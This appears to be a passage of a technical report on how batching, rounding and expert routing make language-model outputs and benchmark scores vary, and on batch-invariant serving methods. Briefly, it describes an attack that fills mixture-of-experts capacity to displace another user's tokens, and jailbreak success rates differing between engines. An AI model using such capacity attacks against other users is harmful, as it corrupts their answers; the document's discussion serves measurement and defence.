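A provider can investigate nondeterminism in its own system much better than outsiders can. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that gave wrong results only at certain batch sizes and with certain model configurations. The fault was in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens in the vocabulary. Routers also use top-k selection, but Anthropic was describing its use in choosing the next token, not in choosing experts.

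In December 2024, Anthropic found that its servers on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. The model calculated its probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the compiler, which translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, could convert some steps to 32-bit precision. Two steps that should have ranked the same token highest could then rank different tokens highest, which sometimes removed the most probable token from the list of candidates. Anthropic added a workaround.

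In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote its code to fix a mismatch in numerical precision and removed an earlier workaround. This exposed a separate compiler bug in approximate top-k, an operation meant to save time by tolerating mistakes among the least probable tokens. It sometimes returned completely wrong results. The failures depended on the batch size, which operations ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

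Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on September 4. It later rolled back the change for Opus 3, where users' complaints were consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It then switched to exact top-k, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

As this case shows, an ordinary software bug can also make a response depend on the batch, and a customer might not be able to tell it apart from rounding or competition. Anthropic's engineers found the cause because they could reduce the problem to a short piece of code, run that code on a CPU, where it gave correct results, and work with the compiler's maintainers. The company's usual evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

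Another of the three faults, unrelated to batching, sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong type of server. Anthropic also runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aims for responses of the same quality on all of them, which is a looser standard than bitwise identical results. A repeated request may therefore get a different answer because it reached a different machine rather than a different batch.

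### What remains undisclosed

Anthropic says in the postmortem that it never reduces model quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. This counts against the possibility that it deliberately gives users worse answers when the servers are busy. Rounding differences could still change answers without making them worse on average, and the statement doesn't address whether an answer could depend on the text of other people's requests. Anthropic also says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure.

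In the documents described here, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't say how their models assign tokens to experts, or whether a particular model has experts at all. Customers don't know whether the servers limit expert capacity, what happens to tokens over the limit, or whether tokens from different customers compete in the same group. They also can't tell whether a provider uses batch-aware routing to save time, or which of its kernels, if any, are batch-invariant.

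The best available guide to closed models is the behavior of open ones. Dropless serving appears to be the normal practice on open-source GPU servers, and rounding alone can produce the kind of variation that customers report, so rounding is more likely than token dropping to explain most of it today. This inference is weaker for models that run on TPUs, where capacity limits were first used. Anthropic confirmed in its postmortem that some Claude requests run on TPUs, but did not say whether or how the servers route tokens to experts.

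## What batch dependence does to evaluation results

Developers compare models mainly by their scores on fixed sets of questions, and they often run each question only once. If the other requests in a batch can change an answer, they can also change the score, although the score usually changes far less than the wording of the answers.

### Text, verdicts and scores

A different batch can change the text of an answer, the verdict on that answer (right or wrong, safe or unsafe), or the total score, but these don't always change together. A model may reach the correct result in different words, which changes the text but not the verdict. Changed verdicts can also cancel out and leave the score the same, as in the earlier example of 100 questions answered twice.

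Verma measured all three effects for prefix caching, a feature that stores a server's computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts with the same start. He gave three models five sets of 200 school mathematics problems under greedy decoding, with the feature off and then on.

| Model | Text changed | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in score |
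|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

(All percentages are shares of the total number of problems.)

With Qwen3-8B, the text changed for almost half of the problems, but only about three answers in 200 became wrong, and about as many became right. For all three models, the average change in score was smaller than its variation between the five sets. This comparison tested prefix caching, which isn't a batch effect. Verma didn't run it for different batches, but the same method would work for them.

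An overall score can also stay steady across repeated runs while results on individual items change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) describes three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed for ten of the requirements. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so ordinary random sampling may explain the changes.

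### Noise and bias

Noise makes a score vary around its average from run to run, and an evaluator can reduce its effect by averaging many runs. Bias shifts the average itself, so averaging more runs under the same conditions doesn't remove it.

A model with a capacity limit can produce this kind of bias. A small batch tends to lose a larger share of its tokens than a huge one, as the earlier example with random routing showed. If an evaluator tests such a model in huge batches and the operator then serves it in small ones, users will lose a much larger share of their tokens than the evaluator did. The evaluator could repeat the test 100 times in huge batches without noticing this difference.

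Batch-aware routing creates a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues found that two batch-aware methods lost accuracy as the batch got smaller, so a test that kept the server full would overstate the quality of answers at quiet times. The mix of requests also matters, because a benchmark often fills the batch with questions on one subject, which tend to need the same experts, whereas a public service handles many subjects at once.

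Rounding is harder to classify. Across many models and tests, it seems to raise scores about as often as it lowers them, as noise would. But the error is usually the same from run to run, and in one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batches of 16, 32 and 64 had identical error statistics. An evaluator who sends the same questions in the same batches may therefore get the same score in every run. The standard deviation across those runs would be zero, but it would not measure how much the score might change in other batches.

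### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 items. The model always passes or always fails 188 of them, and it passes each of the other 12 half the time. If those 12 outcomes are independent, the variance of the number passed is

12 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3

The standard deviation is the square root of 3, or about 1.73 items. Each item is worth half a percentage point, so one run's score has a standard deviation of 0.87 points. The difference between two runs has twice the variance, so its standard deviation is 1.22 points.

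In about 15% of pairs of runs, this model's two scores would differ by two points or more. Someone who didn't know that both runs came from the same model could easily report that difference as an improvement.

Shared batches can break the assumption of independence. If the outcomes of the 12 uncertain items have an average correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

3 × (1 + 11ρ)

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a correction from survey statistics that Didenko and colleagues recommend for repeated answers to the same question. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.87 to 1.25 points. If all 12 items passed or failed together, the standard deviation would be 3 points.

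Items could pass or fail together if a change in server load made a capacity-limited model drop more tokens from many requests at once. Competition between items can instead make one pass when another fails. If two items compete for the last place at an expert, and only the one that gets it passes, then exactly one of them passes in every run. If the 12 uncertain items formed six such pairs, the number of passes would stay the same, even though the 12 individual verdicts kept changing.

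Rounding can also link items. For example, a server might add numbers in one of two orders, depending on a batch size that stays the same throughout each run. If eight of the uncertain items pass with the first order and the other four pass with the second, the model will pass either eight or four of them in every run.

### How much batch size moves a score

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed measurements in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, the first version of the NeurIPS paper on numerical nondeterminism. They tested four dense models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They tested each setup in bfloat16, float16 (another 16-bit format, with more significant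 digits) and 32-bit precision.

These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, across the 12 setups.

| Test and precision | Problems on which the text differed | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems), bfloat16 | 100% | 9.15 points |
| AIME 2024, float16 | 100% | 5.74 points |
| AIME 2024, 32-bit | 0% | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 problems), bfloat16 | 99.6% | 1.04 points |
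| MATH500, float16 | 86.0% | 1.12 points |
| MATH500, 32-bit | 5.8% | 0.12 points |

On MATH500, almost every answer differed somewhere in bfloat16, but the score typically moved by only about a point. (The main text gives a lower figure of 2.2% for differing answers in 32-bit precision.)

The paper's headline result, 9.15 points for AIME, should be interpreted with care. AIME has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. It is also about the standard deviation we would expect if the model had an independent 50% chance on every problem, which isn't plausible. Either the verdicts on different problems were correlated or a few unusual scores inflated the estimate, which comes from only 12 runs.

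Yuan and colleagues also report results where only the batch size changed, with the hardware fixed and bfloat16 precision. This model's scores had standard deviations of 3.3 to 13.5 points on AIME and 0.6 to 1.6 points on MATH500. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, the ranges were 0 to 3.3 and 0.2 to 1.7 points. Each standard deviation comes from just three scores, so the individual values are very rough, but they show that batch size alone can move a score by a point or more.

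Answer length varied too. On AIME, the two reasoning models' answers to the same problem had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens across the setups, compared with about 120 to 210 tokens for the other two models. A different batch size might therefore, by chance, shorten answers about as much as the reported methods for shortening a model's reasoning.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found smaller changes on a larger test. They ran GSM8K's 1,319 mathematics problems on two dense models, first one request at a time and then in batches of four. Across four serving programs, the score changed by at most about half a point.

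Nobody seems to have published the same kind of measurement of how ordinary batching affects a mixture-of-experts model's benchmark scores. Such models might have less stable scores, since a small numerical difference can send a token to another expert.

### Repeated runs on hosted models

Atil and colleagues compared ten supposedly deterministic runs in 2024 and found that accuracy varied by up to 15%. They also reported a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance. These figures amount to choosing the best or worst of the ten answers to each question, so no single run had to come near either extreme.

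They also proposed measuring separately the share of questions on which all runs produce identical text and the share on which all runs give the same final answer. The models are now old, so the size of these effects is mainly of historical interest.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies for GPT-4.1 Nano, repeating each test 30 times. The strategies ranged from a single prompt to searches over many partial answers. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Among the models, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of runs.

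With a success rate of 77%, someone who ran each strategy once would rank the two in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time. If the scores are roughly normal and the runs are independent, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the chance of ranking them correctly to about 95%.

For the strategies and tasks that Potatmitis and colleagues checked, the middle half of the scores was spread about as widely at temperature zero as at 0.7, and sometimes more widely, so random sampling isn't the only source of instability. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the rest comes from batching, because the providers control the batches, the machines and the model updates. Some strategies also make many calls for each answer, which gives a small early difference more chances to grow.

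Effects shared by a whole run explained only 1.2% of the variation in item scores when they compared strategies and 0.6% when they compared models. This suggests that few runs were generally good or bad. But even a weak correlation between items in a run matters when a test has many uncertain items. With 200 of them, a correlation of just 0.02 would make the variance of the total score about five times what it would be if the items were independent.

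### Changes in token probabilities

Text comparisons miss changes in probability too small to alter a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026). They put ten general-knowledge questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 with randomly chosen neighbours and recorded how much each token's probability varied. They stopped at the first point where the text differed, so the tokens they compared always had the same preceding text. None of the four models was sparse. Each had 8 to 12 billion parameters and ran on one processor.

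Probabilities between 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those close to 0% or 100% hardly moved. The amount of variation was similar in all four models. A small shift in log-odds would produce roughly this pattern. For example, a shift of 0.04 changes a probability of 50% by one percentage point, but a probability of 99% by only 0.04 points.

Fu and colleagues infer that some models have steadier benchmark scores because they more often give one token a probability near 1, or because they write shorter answers. They also suggest that an evaluator might be able to estimate how unstable a test will be from a single run by counting the tokens with middling probabilities, which would take much less computation than 30 repeats. This may not work for mixture-of-experts models, though, because a change of expert can occasionally cause a large shift even when one token had a high probability.

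The same study concludes that batching will also affect text at temperatures above zero, because it changes the probabilities from which the software samples. This is true, but average scores may not change much. If batching raises some probabilities and lowers others by a percentage point, most of the effect on the average should cancel out.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by sampling at a temperature of 0.7. For the DeepSeek model in bfloat16, the standard deviation between setups on AIME fell from 1.7 points with 16 samples per problem to 0.4 points with 64. They attribute most of this variation to limited precision. But once rounding changes one sampled token, the rest of the answer is effectively a new random draw, so ordinary sampling noise could be about as large. If the model had a 50% chance on 15 of the 30 problems and was always right or always wrong on the others, sampling alone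 would give a standard deviation of 1.6 points with 16 samples and 0.8 points with 64.

### Differences between inference engines

Changing the inference engine, the software that runs the model, can affect a score much more than changing the batch. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with a reference program on four benchmarks, using the same model weights, GPU type and greedy decoding. They processed one request at a time in the main tests, so other requests can't explain the differences between engines.

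The largest gap was 16.6 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. Most of the gap came from hidden settings. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised repeated words by default, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. (The researchers tested each change separately, so the two gains don't simply add up.)

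Differences in arithmetic had smaller and less predictable effects. On GPQA, a test of 198 science questions, turning off prefix caching raised this model's score by 3.5 points on one engine and lowered it by 0.5 on another. Scores for Qwen3-30B, a sparse model, varied between engines by 5.3 points on GPQA but by only 0.09 on GSM8K.

Repeated runs can also give false confidence. Pape and colleagues used 12 random seeds for every setup, and most of the standard deviations on GPQA and GSM8K were zero. An evaluator who used only one engine might have concluded that the score was exact, even though another engine gave a different score with an equally small spread.

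Verma found a smaller difference when he compared two attention libraries within one engine. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with one and 92.6% with the other. The gap is six answers out of 256 in a single comparison, so it isn't good evidence that the second library is better.

Engine choice can affect measured safety too. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get harmful answers, the attack success rate for the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines. Pape and colleagues didn't trace the cause. Hidden settings may explain much of the difference, as they did in mathematics, so it would be a mistake to cite the figure as the effect of rounding or batching.

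### Consequences for safety testing

Average scores matter less when a single harmful answer would be serious. If a model gives such an answer in 1 of every 1,000 independent attempts on average, an evaluator has a 63% chance of seeing it in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in about 3,000. With greedy decoding and identical batches, all 3,000 attempts may produce the same text, in which case they count as one. If the harmful answer appears only when certain other requests are in the batch, the evaluator has to vary those requests to find it.

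Noise also matters when a score is close to a limit. Suppose a developer may release the model from the worked example only if it fails at most 20 of the 200 items. It always fails 14 items and fails an average of six of the uncertain ones, so its average is exactly 20. It would have a 61% chance of passing on a single run, but a 94% chance if the developer could try up to three times and stop at the first pass. The rule should therefore include the number of runs and how to combine them before testing starts.

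An auditor who replays a logged conversation, for example to investigate why an agent deleted a file, may also get different text from the saved prompt and settings, because the replay is batched with different requests. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that someone altered the log.

Batch-invariant calculations would make replay possible on similar hardware, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) warns that the results still depend on the type of GPU. An operator that switches to a different type may no longer be able to replay old logs exactly.

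Without an exact replay, the auditor can still do a weaker check by feeding the logged text back through the model and looking at the probability of each token. In most of the dense models that Chu and colleagues tested, a token that changed with the batch was still among the top few candidates. If a log from greedy decoding contains a token with very low probability, that deserves investigation. It wouldn't prove tampering, particularly with a sparse model, where a different choice of expert might also explain the token.

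### The case against temperature zero

There is a good argument against measuring a model at temperature zero, which many evaluators use to remove noise, even when the setting works perfectly. Didenko and colleagues quote a warning from Miller, who has written about the statistics of model evaluation, that lowering the temperature may turn noise that an evaluator could average out into variation that they can't.

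Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of giving the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With sampling at temperature one, K answers to each question give an average whose variance between questions is

1/12 + 1/(6K)

The first part of the variance reflects real differences between questions, and the second is sampling noise. The total variance is 1/4 with one sampled answer per question and falls to 1/10 with ten. At temperature zero, every question scores either 0 or 1, so the variance stays at 1/4 however many times the evaluator repeats the test. For a test of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at temperature zero, compared with 2.2 when the evaluator samples ten answers per question.

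Temperature zero can also bias the result. Suppose the model's probability of being right is above one half on most questions and averages 2/3. Greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into certainty, which can raise the score to 3/4. Users who sample from the model would still get the right answer only two times in three. Pape and colleagues add that greedy decoding can make some reasoning models repeat themselves.

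Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend sampling several times and reporting average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. They recommend 32-bit precision for evaluators who can do only one greedy run.

Exact replay is still useful for debugging. If a developer changes one line of serving code and the output changes, they need to know whether the new code or a different batch caused it. Verma separates three standards: averages that agree within a stated range, task results that stay within a tolerance, and output that matches token for token. Debugging and some audits need the third, but a benchmark usually needs only the first.

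A server can exactly replay a sampled answer, even at a nonzero temperature, if its calculations are batch-invariant and it records the random draws. An evaluator can then measure performance with sampling and replay individual answers that need investigation.

### What a report should record

Researchers often leave out details needed to repeat their tests. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had run language models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers without a link to code, only 36% named the inference engine. Of the 6,098 papers that linked directly to a GitHub repository, about 63% linked to one that listed the software it needed.

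Combining the recommendations of Pape and colleagues and Verma with the routing issues specific to sparse models, a useful report would include:

- the exact model files, numerical precision, engine version, attention library and GPUs
- the prompt format, decoding settings, maximum answer length and method of extracting answers
- the number of requests sent at once, their order, the limit on batch size, any other traffic on the server and whether prefix caching was on
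- for a mixture-of-experts model, any capacity limit, the treatment of overflowing tokens, any batch-aware routing and the way the experts were spread over GPUs
- the result of every item in every run, as well as the average

Users of a hosted model can't know most of this, but they can record the provider, the full model name, the dates, all the settings they sent and any system fingerprint they received.

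The answer length limit and the extraction method can affect a score far more than the batch does. Verma raised Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K from 0.08% to 93.18% by increasing only this limit, from 8 to 1,024 tokens. Applying three extraction methods to one fixed set of answers gave scores from 54.6% to 90.4%.

### How many runs a difference needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference and on how much the score varies. If each run's score has a standard deviation of s points and the true difference between two models is d points, each model needs about

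15.7 × s² / d²

runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test. The table applies it to two models that are both as variable as the one in the worked example.

| True difference | Runs per model if items are independent | Runs per model if uncertain items have a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 7 |
| 1 point | 12 | 25 |
| 0.5 points | 48 | 99 |

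These numbers apply only if the evaluator already knows s. Estimating s takes extra runs. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least nine to tell whether a system varied too much for a five-point difference to be reliable. They chose 30, which narrowed the typical 95% confidence interval to less than two points.

The runs also have to use different batches. An evaluator can shuffle the questions, vary the number of requests sent at once, and spread the runs over several days if the model is on a hosted service. If the model has a capacity limit or uses batch-aware routing, the batches should resemble those on the live server in size and content. Otherwise, the same bias could remain even after 99 runs.

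More runs can't make up for having too few questions. Even if 12 runs show that one model is better on 200 questions, it may not be better on 200 new ones. A model that scores 80% on 200 randomly chosen questions has a standard error of 2.8 points from the choice of questions alone. Didenko and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the repeated answers to each question before calculating the error across questions. Treating 12 runs of 200 questions as 2,400 independent answers would give an error of 0.8 points, which is too small because the test still contained only 200 questions.

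## Ways to make a request's output independent of its batch

Averaging many runs makes a benchmark score steadier, but it doesn't make any single answer repeatable. To make an answer repeatable, the operator has to stop the batch from affecting it, and the two main causes need different remedies. Dropless serving stops tokens from competing for places at an expert, but the server may still add a token's numbers in a different order when the batch changes. Batch-invariant arithmetic fixes that order, but tokens can still be displaced when an expert is full. In the earlier example, request A would fill expert 1 and displace request B's first token even if the computer never rounded a number.

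Most research on repeatable serving deals only with rounding. It usually assumes that each request's output is mathematically a function of its own input. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *DETENT*, and Zhao and colleagues rely on it in their proof for CoRun. It holds for a dropless model with ordinary token-choice routing, but fails if the server limits expert capacity across requests or uses batch-aware routing, so an operator has to deal with those before rounding.

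### Removing the competition for places

The simplest remedy is to set no capacity limit and use the router's choices unchanged, without batch-aware routing. Other requests can then affect which experts process a token only through rounding. However, every layer has to wait for its busiest expert, so the server gives up speedups like the 85% that *Capacity-Aware Inference* reports for Mixtral.

An operator who needs to limit how many tokens each expert accepts can apply the limit within each request instead of across the batch, so that a request's tokens compete only with each other for places. The server must also divide each prompt the same way every time, because otherwise the load from other users can change how a prompt is divided and therefore its output. Suppose a layer has eight experts, two experts per token and a capacity factor of 1, and a 1,000-token prompt sends 250 tokens to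 one expert, 200 of them from its first half. If the server processes the whole prompt at once, the expert has 250 places, enough for all of these tokens. If the server is busy and processes the prompt in two halves, the expert has only 125 places for each half, and 75 tokens from the first half lose theirs.

Giving each customer separate batches stops one customer's text from affecting another's, whatever the model does inside the batch. It doesn't eliminate rounding differences, because the size of a customer's batch still depends on how many requests that customer has running. It also reduces throughput. In a test on the dense model Llama-3.1-8B, *LLM-42* reports that adding an eleventh request to a batch of ten raised total output from 845 to 931 tokens per second, so the extra request barely slowed the others. Sparse models lose even more from separate batches. Sixteen customers generating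 one token each on Qwen3-30B would need 16 × 8 = 128 loads of expert weights per layer if the server ran them separately. Oncescu and colleagues measured about 49 when similar numbers of requests shared a batch.

Models trained with expert choice need a different remedy. Expert Threshold routing, which Sun and colleagues tested, gives each expert a fixed cut-off score instead of comparing tokens within the batch. In the earlier example, a token from request A that scored 0.35 at expert 4 displaced one from request B that scored 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.25, the expert would process both.

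The expert's load now varies with the traffic, so the server needs room for every token that passes the cut-off. If the operator added a capacity limit, tokens would again compete for places. Continually adjusting the cut-offs to recent traffic would also bring back this competition, but more slowly. Rounding can still push a score across a cut-off it nearly equals.

Choosing experts with a fixed formula based on the token's number in the vocabulary avoids both problems, because neither other requests nor rounding can change the choice. The drawback is that the same token goes to the same experts in every context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on two large open mixture-of-experts models, describes using this method in the first several layers and an ordinary router in the later ones.

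### Why random defences make answers less repeatable

Hayes and colleagues tried three defences against their buffer overflow attack: shuffling the order of the requests, raising expert capacity, and sampling experts at random instead of always taking the highest-scoring ones.

Shuffling the batch takes away the attacker's control over who comes last. In a batch of eight, the victim would be last only one time in eight. Shuffling also makes the attacker's search harder, because the same batch can give a different result each time, so the attacker can't easily tell whether the latest change to their tokens helped. But it doesn't create any more places, so when the victim moves forward, another request loses a place instead.

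Sampled routing makes it harder for an attacker to know which expert to fill. The token in the first section had router scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. If the router drew one expert at random according to the softmax of all four scores, the token would go to its best expert only about 61% of the time. The other 39% of the time, the defence itself would send the token to a different expert, even without an attack.

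Both methods therefore give up run-to-run determinism. If a capacity-limited server assigns places in a fixed order, repeating the same complete batch gives the same result. With random order or sampled experts, the result can change unless the operator also records and reuses the random draws. These defences suit an operator who worries about targeted attacks and doesn't need to replay answers.

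Raising the experts' capacity involves no randomness, but it guarantees protection only when every expert has room for the whole batch. The server is then dropless, meaning that it never drops a token because an expert is full.

### Batch-invariant kernels, step by step

Once other requests can affect which experts a token uses only through rounding, the operator can deal with the rounding itself. The most direct way is to rewrite the kernels so that they add a token's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite only three operations, because the others handle each number separately and don't add numbers together.

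Normalisation (RMSNorm) is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant, because the order of addition changes only when there are fewer tokens than cores. The batch-invariant version then leaves the spare cores idle instead of splitting a sum between them, which matters little because small batches finish quickly anyway. The alternative is to split every sum the same way at every batch size, which keeps more cores busy in small batches but adds needless work in large ones.

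For matrix multiplication, the lab used the same tile size and the same way of computing a tile for every batch. Each core computes complete sums for its tile. Tensor cores are the parts of a GPU that multiply small blocks of numbers. The kernel also has to use the same tensor-core instruction every time, because different instructions may add the products in different orders. If the instruction handles 256 rows and the batch has only 32, seven-eighths of the work is wasted. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use tensor cores at all.

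The lab's kernel, which it hadn't fully optimised, was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library. The gap can be much larger. In *LLM-42*'s test of one of Llama-3.1-8B's multiplications on an H100 GPU, the same kind of kernel had a peak speed 63% below that of cuBLAS.

Attention is harder because its sums run over the earlier tokens of the request, and the server may process those tokens all at once or in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached and new tokens separately. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it groups the additions differently. The lab solves this by writing the new tokens' keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that the kernel always processes one continuous list.

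In the decode step, each request has one new token but may have thousands of old ones to read. Leaving cores idle would be too slow here, so the kernel has to split the sum over those tokens into pieces. Ordinary kernels use enough pieces to keep the chip busy and divide the tokens evenly among them. They might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, or into two pieces of 500 on a busier server. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

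The lab then timed how long Qwen3-8B took to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, and the first deterministic version took 55. A deterministic version with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. These timings come from a September 2025 demonstration and are weak evidence of how fast such kernels can be.

### What DeepSeek built

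*DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels designed to give bitwise identical results in training and inference. For attention, DeepSeek rejected splitting a request's sum in the usual way, which can leave cores idle. For example, if a GPU has 100 free cores and 120 requests of equal length, the first 100 requests occupy all the cores, and then the last 20 leave 80 cores idle.

DeepSeek uses two kernels. The first handles the full rounds and gives each request to one core. The second handles the last, partly filled round and spreads each request over several cores, which exchange data through fast shared memory. DeepSeek designed the second kernel to add the numbers in the same order as the first, so both produce the same bits for a given request.

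For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and stopped splitting sums in most cases. DeepSeek says that, after further tuning, DeepGEMM matched or beat the speed of ordinary split multiplication in most major scenarios. It calls the attention overhead "negligible" and the overall overhead minimal, but its description of the kernels includes no timings.

One exception is a multiplication with only 24 outputs, which still needs splitting when the batch is very small. DeepSeek adds the pieces in a fixed order in a second kernel, which makes the operation deterministic from run to run. That wouldn't be enough for batch invariance if larger batches used a different split, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how it deals with this.

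### Generating first and checking afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every token, although rounding changes only a few. *LLM-42* proposes generating text with the ordinary fast kernels and checking it afterwards. For a request that needs a repeatable answer, the server works as follows:

1. Process the prompt without mixing it freely with other prompts, so that the first output token is repeatable.
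2. Generate the next few dozen tokens in ordinary shared batches.
3. Run those tokens through the model again in a pass that always has the same size.
4. If the check agrees, release the tokens to the user, along with one more that the check produced. If it disagrees, keep the tokens before the first difference, take the check's token at that point, and discard the rest.
5. Replace the stored keys and values with those from the check, even if the tokens agreed, because small differences there could change a later token.

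The check is efficient because the model can process all the tokens in parallel, as it does with a prompt. Longer windows make it more efficient, but more text is wasted when a token fails the check. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46.4% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that it adds overhead only to the requests that need repeatable answers. At 12 requests per second on H100 GPUs, Llama-3.1-8B had a median response time of 2.15 seconds with ordinary serving and 2.21 seconds when 2% of the requests used LLM-42. With SGLang's deterministic mode, which applies to every request, the median was 4.64 seconds.

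That comparison is out of date. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, whose deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast as in the version LLM-42 was built on. Their own system, which makes every request repeatable, had lower median response times than LLM-42 did with only 2% of requests protected. LLM-42 had up to 2.6% higher throughput on long documents when no more than 20% of requests needed protection. Xin and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, but they checked that their port of LLM-42 performed within about 1% of the official version in online tests.

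Chu and colleagues run the check even less often. Their system, MarginGate, runs it only at steps where the gap between the two highest token scores is below a threshold. They tested increasingly high thresholds on mathematics problems and chose the lowest one at which every answer matched the reference.

| Model | Steps checked | Extra time with MarginGate | Extra time with LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|
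| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

(All figures are for batches of eight on an A6000, an older workstation GPU.)

For the reasoning model in the last row, selective checking took longer than checking everything, partly because the prototype couldn't correct a single stored entry in the middle of an answer and had to restart from an earlier point.

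The threshold is also only an estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chu and colleagues measured a maximum change of 0.91 in any score, which suggests that a threshold of 1.81 should be enough. But at 2.0, 1.7% of answers still differed, and they had to raise the threshold to 4.0. Other prompts might need a higher threshold. Steps that skip the check also keep their slightly different keys and values, so MarginGate aims to produce the same text but not bit-identical internal values.

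These experiments tested both systems only on dense models, and MarginGate looks riskier than LLM-42 for sparse ones. MarginGate relies on near-ties between tokens to detect risk, so it could miss a near-tie at a router. LLM-42 checks every token, so it doesn't depend on spotting near-ties.

### Keeping the batch the same size

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, mainly has to keep the batch size constant, because a request's position in the batch rarely affects rounding. It processes prompts one at a time, then generates text in batches of exactly 256 tokens, filling any empty slots with blank tokens. It turns off attention-sum splitting during generation and ties each request's random draws to the request instead of its slot.

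CoRun holds the total number of tokens in the batch fixed, but the number at each expert still varies with the text. Xin and colleagues report that the servers pick the settings for their combined expert kernel from the total, so this variation doesn't change the settings.

CoRun also passed a direct test on three large sparse models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts alone and then together, and every token and log-probability matched exactly. The answers had at most eight tokens, far too few for comparing text alone, but comparing exact log-probabilities also detects changes too small to alter a token.

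CoRun had 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The gains were smallest on traffic with a few very long answers, because near the end the server was filling almost all of its 256 slots with padding. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once it padded beyond 64 slots. CoRun also processes prompts one by one. In a test with Qwen3-235B, this took the first 30 seconds, during which it generated nothing further, while the ordinary server finished the whole job in 37 seconds. CoRun therefore suits overnight benchmarks better than a chat service, where users would notice the wait.

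### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The trouble is that the server switches between them as the batch changes, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. DETENT keeps the fast kernels and stops the switching:

1. A programmer writes the server's rules for choosing kernels in a small language that software can analyse.
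2. A solver traces every path by which the batch can influence the choice and finds the smallest set of values that would block them all. For Qwen3-30B, there were nine.
3. A tuner tries different settings for those values on sample traffic and picks the fastest combination.
4. The server keeps the settings fixed. If a batch doesn't meet the conditions of the chosen kernel, the server stops with an error instead of switching to another.

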